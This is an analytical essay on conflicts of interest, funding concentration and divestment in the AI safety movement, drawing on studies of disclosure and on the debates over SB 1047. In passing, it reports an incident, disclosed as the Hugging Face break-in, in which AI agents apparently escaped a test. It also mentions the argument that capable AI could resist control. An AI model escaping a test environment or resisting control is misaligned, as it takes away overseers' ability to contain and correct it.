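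The movement also has trouble giving a single answer. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, but admits that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Robinson said the movement was "on an up", citing attendance at the conference. But attendance measures enthusiasm among people who are already interested, so it doesn't show what sceptics think.

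### Who still consults these experts

AI companies certainly still use evaluators from the AI safety movement. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, saying that it provided "little evidence" about the overall risk and that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic still gave METR's staff employee-like access that autumn. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio, another nonprofit, and had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to use independent outside auditors or evaluators. The administration was attacking the AI safety movement, but its accord increased demand for a service that few organisations outside the movement could provide.

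OpenAI, which had demanded to know who funded its critics, brought in Redwood Research after the Hugging Face break-in. Evidently it didn't think Coefficient's money disqualified Redwood. But a company chooses an evaluator for its skill and because its name reassures others, and it may accept ties that a member of the public would not.

Legislators also kept working with people the critics had attacked. Encode helped with SB 53, which became law, and Horizon's fellows went on working in both parties' offices. But the break-in that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed moved Congress most in 2026. Two days after the disclosure, Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, saying in his press release that the danger was "no longer theoretical". Wang points out that Lieu had taken donations from Anthropic. Even so, the bill shows how a public incident can partly substitute for an expert's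 credibility, because lawmakers no longer have to take anyone's word that AI agents can escape a test.

The response from the press has been mixed. Newsrooms still take Tarbell's reporters, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of extinction, led to weeks of serious coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had been more sceptical in April. In an article about AI safety groups recruiting content creators to spread their warnings, it wrote that most experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. That dispute is about evidence, so it would remain even if donors sold all their shares.

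### What polls have asked the public

The available polls are about AI, and none measures trust in AI safety groups. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The article adds that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign. Polling by Blue Rose Research, cited by Johnston, suggested that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the previous year.

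These results don't show that the public trusts Coefficient or METR. Someone can fear AI because of the Hugging Face break-in without having heard of either, or can distrust the whole industry, including the people it invites to check its work. Most of the 63 percent have probably never heard about Moskovitz's shares, so they can't have credited him for giving them up.

Sacks drew a stronger conclusion from a different poll, in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. He blamed the donors' "propaganda money" for the gap. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including their media and recent economic growth, so comparing them at one time can't isolate the effect of a few foundations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a further objection to Roytburg. He said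 people mostly worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

### Experiments on disclosed conflicts

Nobody has tested how people respond to these steps, so the best evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers, who earned more for accurate guesses, saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine it closely before suggesting a figure.

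The researchers paid some advisers more when the guess was accurate. They paid others more when it was high, and in half of those cases the guesser knew this.

| Adviser's pay | Did the guesser know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded accurate guesses | Yes | About $16.50 |
| Rewarded high guesses | No | About $20 |
| Rewarded high guesses | Yes | About $24 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so they made larger errors and earned less money. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

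Two differences should make a policy expert less likely to exaggerate than a student adviser. The students were anonymous and would never have to defend their figures, whereas Karnofsky disclosed his marriage in an essay under his own name that anyone could criticise. The students also knew which answer would earn them money, while an expert who holds AI shares may not know whether a proposed law would raise or lower their price. An honest expert could still feel freer to exaggerate after a disclosure without noticing it, so readers shouldn't treat a disclosure as proof of extra care.

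The first row of the table is the most relevant to divestment. Advisers with no incentive to push the figure up gave much lower suggestions than either of the other groups, which supports removing a conflict of interest rather than just disclosing it. But those advisers also had an incentive to be accurate, which an expert doesn't gain by selling her shares, so divestment may help less than the experiment suggests.

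Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on conflicts in the first place. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who were given the choice were more likely to avoid a conflict if they would otherwise have to disclose it. That fits Hendrycks's later practice of taking token pay and no shares.

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested how disclosures affect readers rather than advisers. They sent 503 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied whether each trial's quality was high, medium or low, and whether its summary listed a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder.

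The doctors were much less willing to prescribe a drug when a company, rather than the NIH, had paid for the trial. The odds of greater willingness fell by nearly half (an odds ratio of 0.52). For example, if 60 of every 100 doctors were fairly willing to prescribe after reading about the NIH trial, about 44 would be after reading about the company's. Company funding also lowered the doctors' ratings of the trial's rigour and their confidence in its results, compared with no mention of funding.

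This penalty was about the same for rigorous trials as for poor ones, so the doctors were marking down good research because of who paid for it. They also took quality into account. A rigorous trial roughly tripled the odds of greater willingness compared with one of medium rigor, which would raise the same 60 doctors in 100 to about 82.

This result is partly discouraging for AI safety groups, because naming a distrusted funder reduces trust even when the work is good, and saying nothing reduces it less as long as nobody finds out. That helps explain why Tarbell's openness didn't protect it. The encouraging part of the result applies less well to AI safety, because doctors are trained to judge a trial's methods, while most legislators and voters can't tell a good evaluation of an AI model from a bad one, so they are likely to rely more on the funder's name. AI safety also has no equivalent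 of the NIH, a large public funder that nearly every reader regards as neutral.

The doctors also had no reason to want the research to be wrong, whereas Sacks and OpenAI had reasons to reject what AI safety groups were saying. The experiment can't show how people respond to a disclosure when they are looking for grounds to dismiss the speaker. Neither experiment tested what happens to trust after someone gives up a tie, as Hendrycks and Moskovitz did.

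### Judging the steps without a comparison group

The attacks of 2026 don't by themselves show that the steps failed, because we don't know how many attacks there would have been without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group attracts ten hostile articles a year. It sells its shares, which by itself would halve the number. In the same year, Congress considers a bill that could cost AI companies billions, which would triple it. The group now gets 15 articles (10 × 0.5 × 3), so the sale seems to have backfired, but without it there would have been 30.

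Something like this probably happened in September 2026. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism was a cult and that METR could not be trusted. Each became much more common right after Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Johnston's group received a subpoena from OpenAI, and he chose accounts that were already pushing these arguments, so his study is better evidence about timing than about how common such views are. The timing suggests that the volume of criticism depended mainly on how likely regulation seemed. A donor's decision about shares 18 months earlier could have had a real effect that doesn't show up in the total.

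Comparing people who took steps with people who didn't is little better, because the people under most pressure are the most likely to take a step. Critics attack Moskovitz, who gave up his Anthropic shares, more than Tallinn, who is not known to have done so. This doesn't show that giving up shares attracts criticism. Moskovitz gives away far more money, which makes him a more important target and also gave him more reason to act.

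Continued influence does not prove that the steps worked. Congressional offices and newsrooms get free staff from Horizon and Tarbell, and AI companies have few other places to find people who can test their models. All of them might have kept working with these groups even if nobody had disclosed or sold anything. Google DeepMind's decision to pay Epoch is stronger evidence, though it comes from a single customer.

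A survey experiment could answer part of the question fairly cheaply. Researchers could show a random sample of Americans the same expert's warning about AI and tell one group nothing about the expert's funding, another that the expert's main donor owns shares in Anthropic, and a third that the donor used to own shares but gave them to a charity. If the third group trusted the expert no more than the second did, divestment would be a poor way to win over the public, whatever its other merits. The study would need a sponsor with no financial ties to Good Ventures or to an AI company.

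## Whether the steps conceded the critics' case

If Dan Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan were harmless, why did he give them up? A sceptic could ask the same about the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna transferred, or the disclosure rules that Epoch tightened. Critics rarely spell out the argument behind the question, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People change an arrangement under attack only if it was wrong.
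2. By changing it, they admit that money shaped their views.
3. Their views therefore deserve less weight.

A news report can suggest this conclusion without stating it. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on a United Nations panel with close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies the panel assessed. The headline presented the UN's admission as a result of the newspaper's investigation. Ahmed deserves credit if he found ties that the UN should have disclosed. But a hurried reader could take the admission to mean that the panel's findings were biased, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

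### Does changing an arrangement admit that it was wrong?

Professional rules often tell people to give up ties that have done no harm. The National Academies committee said conflict-of-interest policies have two purposes, protecting professional judgement and sustaining public confidence in it. A tie can damage that confidence even if it never affects anyone's judgement. *Guidelines for Conflict of Interest*, from the American university WPI, notes that people may refuse to take part in a study if they think the investigator will profit from the result, so an honest investigator can lose volunteers because of shares that never influenced her.

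Gray Swan said Hendrycks would divest "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". That wording was too mild, because he had an actual conflict. By divesting, he in effect accepted that his critics were right that someone promoting SB 1047 shouldn't own part of a company that might gain from it. The timing also counts against him, because the precaution came three weeks after he testified to legislators and would have been worth more beforehand. But none of this amounts to admitting that he supported the bill for the money.

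Epoch conceded more. It apologised for its contract with OpenAI and changed its practice because the arrangement was wrong. The fault was in how Epoch had treated the mathematicians. Epoch did not concede that the problems were poor or that OpenAI's score was false.

Other steps don't fit the claim that they conceded the critics' case. METR stopped taking gifts from AI company employees before the critics' attacks of autumn 2026. Good Ventures stopped funding research on digital minds in 2024 and reopened the subject a year later, which would be strange if stopping had been an admission that the grants were wrong.

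Critics also can't consistently count both keeping and selling shares as evidence of bias, which would leave the accused with no innocent option. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an expert's shares are swaying him, and a 50 percent chance that he will sell them. If a sale would raise the observer's first estimate to 40 percent, a refusal to sell has to lower it to 20 percent, because the two results must average 30.

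If anything, selling shares should slightly lower the estimate of how much money sways the seller, since someone strongly swayed by money would find it harder to give up. The effect is small when the shares are a minor part of the person's wealth or when the bad publicity from keeping them would hurt the person more than selling would.

### Admitting a tie is not admitting a bought belief

According to the National Academies committee, once a financial interest has distorted a professional's judgement, the problem is mainly a different offence, such as scientific misconduct or taking kickbacks, and calls for different procedures from a conflict of interest. The concession argument ignores this distinction, since someone who admits to a conflict of interest has not admitted to that offence.

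Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants and at one time sat on Anthropic's board, wrote about what his own reasoning had told him since 2010. He had concluded that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose nearly all power over their lives, though he was less sure when he took other people's views into account. By his account, he reached his conclusion five years before Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety and 11 years before Anthropic existed, so neither organisation's money can have created the belief, though money could have made it harder to abandon.

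Muehlhauser also posted examples, collected by a colleague, of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies. A reader asked whether Open Philanthropy had funded one person on the list, a journalist at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. It hadn't, and Muehlhauser corrected the list. The remaining examples show that people could take the money and still criticise the companies, but not how many others kept quiet, because the colleague had gathered whatever was easy to find.

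The critics' stronger charge is that funders decide who gets heard, which can be true even if nobody changed their beliefs for money. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 forum essay, applies this charge to the expected donations from Anthropic's staff: "Nobody needs to make a phone call." The author considers the objection that Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, and that drug company employees donate to groups critical of their industry, but replies that donors need only agree enough for their combined choices to skew the field. People who work together, share friends and own shares in the same company may well agree that much.

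Suppose that 50 researchers expect an AI catastrophe and 50 do not, and a donor funds 40 of the worried ones and five of the others. The public now hears from eight worried experts for every unworried one. A listener who treats this as a survey of expert opinion will be badly misled, even though every expert is sincere and none has changed their mind. An expert who sells some shares does not admit to this problem or solve it.

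### When a speaker's interests matter

The source of a claim does not settle whether it is true. Even Bass, who wrote that METR could not "be trusted to provide independent assessments", allowed that AI "might be getting scarier, sure". He argued that alarm about AI would grow with Anthropic's wealth whatever the facts were. If he is right, we can infer little about the danger from the volume of warnings, but we can't infer that AI is safe either.

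A speaker's interests matter more when listeners can't check what the speaker says. Anyone could read SB 1047 and check what Hendrycks said about its audits, and most of what he said was correct. His shares were a reason to check carefully, but they were irrelevant once a reader had done so.

Outsiders can't do the same with METR's work inside Anthropic because much of the evidence is confidential, so METR's ties matter more. The National Academies committee made a similar point about medicine, where many decisions are close calls and people may accept a decision mainly because they trust whoever made it.

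Warnings about extinction are harder to check than a public bill but easier to check than a confidential assessment. Readers can examine the argument that a very capable AI system might resist control, but they can't check an expert's estimate that the chance of disaster is 10 percent rather than 1 percent, because it depends heavily on judgement. The expert's financial interests are a reason to give the estimate less weight, but not to ignore the argument.

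The concession argument also gets the effect of divestment backwards. If Hendrycks's shares were a reason to doubt him, that reason weakened once he agreed to give them up. His agreement doesn't change how much caution his testimony of 2 July 2024 deserves, but his later statements about AI laws deserve less.

Ordinary readers don't clearly separate doubts about a scientist from doubts about the evidence. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues showed 439 students and 199 other adults scientific claims with an attack on the evidence, the scientist or both. Attacks on the scientist seemed to reduce belief in the claims as much as attacks on the evidence. According to The Psychologist, this reaction isn't strictly illogical, since past cheating is a fair reason to doubt someone's current work, but critics can allege a conflict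 of interest fairly easily.

### The complaint that too little changed

Other critics think the steps conceded far too little, because they dealt with particular people, shares and names while the same donors went on deciding which experts could make a living. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement had grown too close to AI companies. He also thought the movement was too open to handing the future to AI, and wanted humanists to take the lead instead. Selling shares could not resolve that second objection, because it is about what people in the movement believe.

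The complaint about careers predates most of the steps. In *Criticism thread what things should OpenPhil improve on*, a forum user wrote that one Open Philanthropy grantmaker could block funding for someone whose work a respected researcher found extremely valuable, and that the unfunded person might then leave the field altogether. The user also thought that close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff and living near San Francisco had become almost necessary for getting a grant.

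A commenter who had spent time in Berkeley gave a less sinister explanation. People who cared about AI safety moved there to be near each other, and grantmakers and researchers ended up sharing offices, parties and friends. If Open Philanthropy refused to fund any group with a personal tie to its staff, many grantmakers could hardly date anyone they knew. This explains how the conflicts arose, but applicants in Britain or on the American east coast would still be at a disadvantage.

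As a modest remedy, the original poster proposed publishing the share of funding in each area that went to groups whose leaders had, or once had, intimate relationships with grantmakers. Coefficient's current policy requires staff to declare relationships internally. A published percentage would let outsiders judge how common such ties are while protecting people's privacy.

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, made the fullest case about concentration in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). He compared Coefficient to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He thinks the best test of whether a funder is too dominant is whether anyone else could become a grantee's main supporter if that funder left, and that nobody could for many of Coefficient's grantees. In AI safety, Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder. Lewars had sat in strategy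 meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?"

Lewars would profit if more donors wanted advice, and he also manages a small fund of his own. He admitted this and told readers to discount his argument accordingly. They can check his comparison of funders' sizes themselves, but they must take his word for what people said in the meetings.

The steps did little about this dependence. Hendrycks's divestment and Karnofsky's departure each changed one person's position. When Open Philanthropy chose a new name, its leaders already knew that its "core approach and values wouldn't be changing". The renaming is also a poor example of admitting fault, because people who think their approach was wrong don't usually promise to keep it.

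### Would anyone else pay?

The funders' best answer is that most of this work would not exist without them, and that a researcher with one dominant donor is better off than one with none. Lewars quotes Coefficient telling other donors that it could usually find them AI safety projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was funding. If that is right, good projects still needed money, and the couple were not crowding out other donors.

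The share of money that came from other donors is disputed. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, including for his own AI policy team. Coefficient's later figures suggest about 85 percent for 2024, although Habryka had also wanted to exclude gifts that donors would have made anyway. Forecasters on Metaculus at one point estimated a 43 percent chance that effective altruism would have another donor on the scale of Good Ventures in 2026.

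This answer justifies the couple's decision to pay, but it doesn't show that the people they employ should choose nearly all the grants. One suggestion in the forum thread about Open Philanthropy was "regranting", in which a funder gives money to many people who each make their own grants. A commenter suspected that the regrantors would mostly be people who already received the funder's money. Lewars similarly worries that new foundations might hire people with the same views or poach staff from existing funders. He thinks they could recruit more widely, for example among the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs.

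The danger he takes most seriously is that one of many funders will back a harmful project that all the others have refused. The table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off. The funders decide independently, and each has a 40 percent chance of rejecting a good project and a 5 percent chance of backing a harmful one.

| Number of funders | Chance that all reject a good project | Chance that at least one backs a harmful project |
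|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |
| 15 | Almost zero | 54% |

On these numbers, adding a second funder rescues many good projects, but adding a fifteenth rescues almost none and adds risk. That supports Lewars's preference for a handful of large funders who share their assessments. But if they all hire from the same circle in Berkeley, their decisions won't be independent, so adding funders will rescue fewer good projects than the table suggests.

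### Is it wise to yield?

People who think that making concessions only encourages opponents can cite SB 1047. Scott Alexander wrote in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* that the bill's supporters had already weakened it considerably and that "Big Tech just ignored the concessions". Opponents had called the bill a plot by the large AI companies, and he didn't think any of them changed their minds even after OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it.

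Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, urged its supporters to keep compromising. In a passage Alexander quoted, Ball proposed splitting the bill into separate questions, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. He warned that the AI safety movement could become a general anti-technology cause if it allied with everyone who disliked AI. Alexander answered with a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise". California's passage of SB 53 a year later, after legislators had removed its audit requirement, gives Ball some support. But that compromise was over what the law should require, so it doesn't show that selling shares wins votes.

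Alexander thought his side had won over some people on the left by standing up to technology companies. Socialists had accused his side of exaggerating AI's dangers to help those companies, and he now wondered whether they had sincerely believed this. He cited friendly articles in two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*. The evidence is weak, because the *Jacobin* writer was an effective altruist and the editor of *Current Affairs* said using AI had changed his mind. Still, the audience for a concession includes people who have not yet taken sides.

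Some concessions to critics probably do backfire. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a forum post, warns people who came to AI safety through effective altruism against disparaging the movement, because clever readers will connect it to particular views about AI anyway, so disparaging one also damages the other. Hendrycks avoided this by giving up a financial interest without disowning his allies or his opinions.

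A more serious objection is that AI safety groups are accepting a standard their opponents ignore. Johnston, who thinks any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, concluded that the accusation of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". Andreessen Horowitz, for example, invests in AI companies and funds political groups that oppose regulating them.

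Pointing out critics' own financial interests may not help much. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports a 2025 experiment in which people read about a scientist whose claim was disputed. When the challenger had a vested interest, average trust in the scientist rose only from 6.05 to 6.32, and only readers with greater scientific literacy responded to the conflict. Trust rose more, from 5.83 to 6.54, when the challenger lacked relevant expertise. An AI safety group may therefore gain more by showing that its critics are wrong about the technology than by investigating what shares they own.

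Admitting a bias may not impress people much either. *Will the Real Junk Science Please Stand Up?* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, describes disputes over genetically modified crops and climate change in which each side accuses the other of distorting the evidence to suit its interests. The author wonders how impressed we should be by a group that admits its biases. An admission is useful if it tells readers what to check, but it doesn't correct a biased result.

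The National Academies committee thought similar cases should get similar treatment across institutions, because unequal treatment can undermine the ethical basis of the rules. On that view, AI safety groups should keep their standards even though investors have none, and should ask that anyone who advises a legislature on AI, on either side, disclose shares in companies the law would affect.

Medicine has long argued about whether strict rules drive out people with expertise. Rothman (1993) likened such rules to McCarthyism in the title of his paper, *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*. The cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum revived the argument in three essays for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to The New Republic, she argued that unreasonable prejudice against researchers with industry ties led fewer of them to work with drug companies, which slowed research.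 The magazine's article described her questions as worthwhile but also expressed concern about bad science by biased researchers. In *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell (2015), the last two of them former editors of the journal that published her, called her essays a "seriously flawed and inflammatory attack" on conflict-of-interest policies.

Her worry applies to AI because much of the knowledge about the most capable models is held by the companies that build them. A rule against anyone who has ever worked for one of these companies would exclude many of the people best able to evaluate the others. The National Academies committee would allow exceptions in cases like this. For example, a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery may help design an early trial if nobody else can make sure the product is safe and the institution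 limits the risk of bias.

The steps taken in AI safety have been milder than a ban, and neither Hendrycks nor Karnofsky left the field. Evaluators that refused money have stayed in it too. A commenter replying to Muehlhauser recalled that the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, had accepted a grant from Open Philanthropy but later avoided its money for a time because of conflicts of interest. METR has also found other donors.
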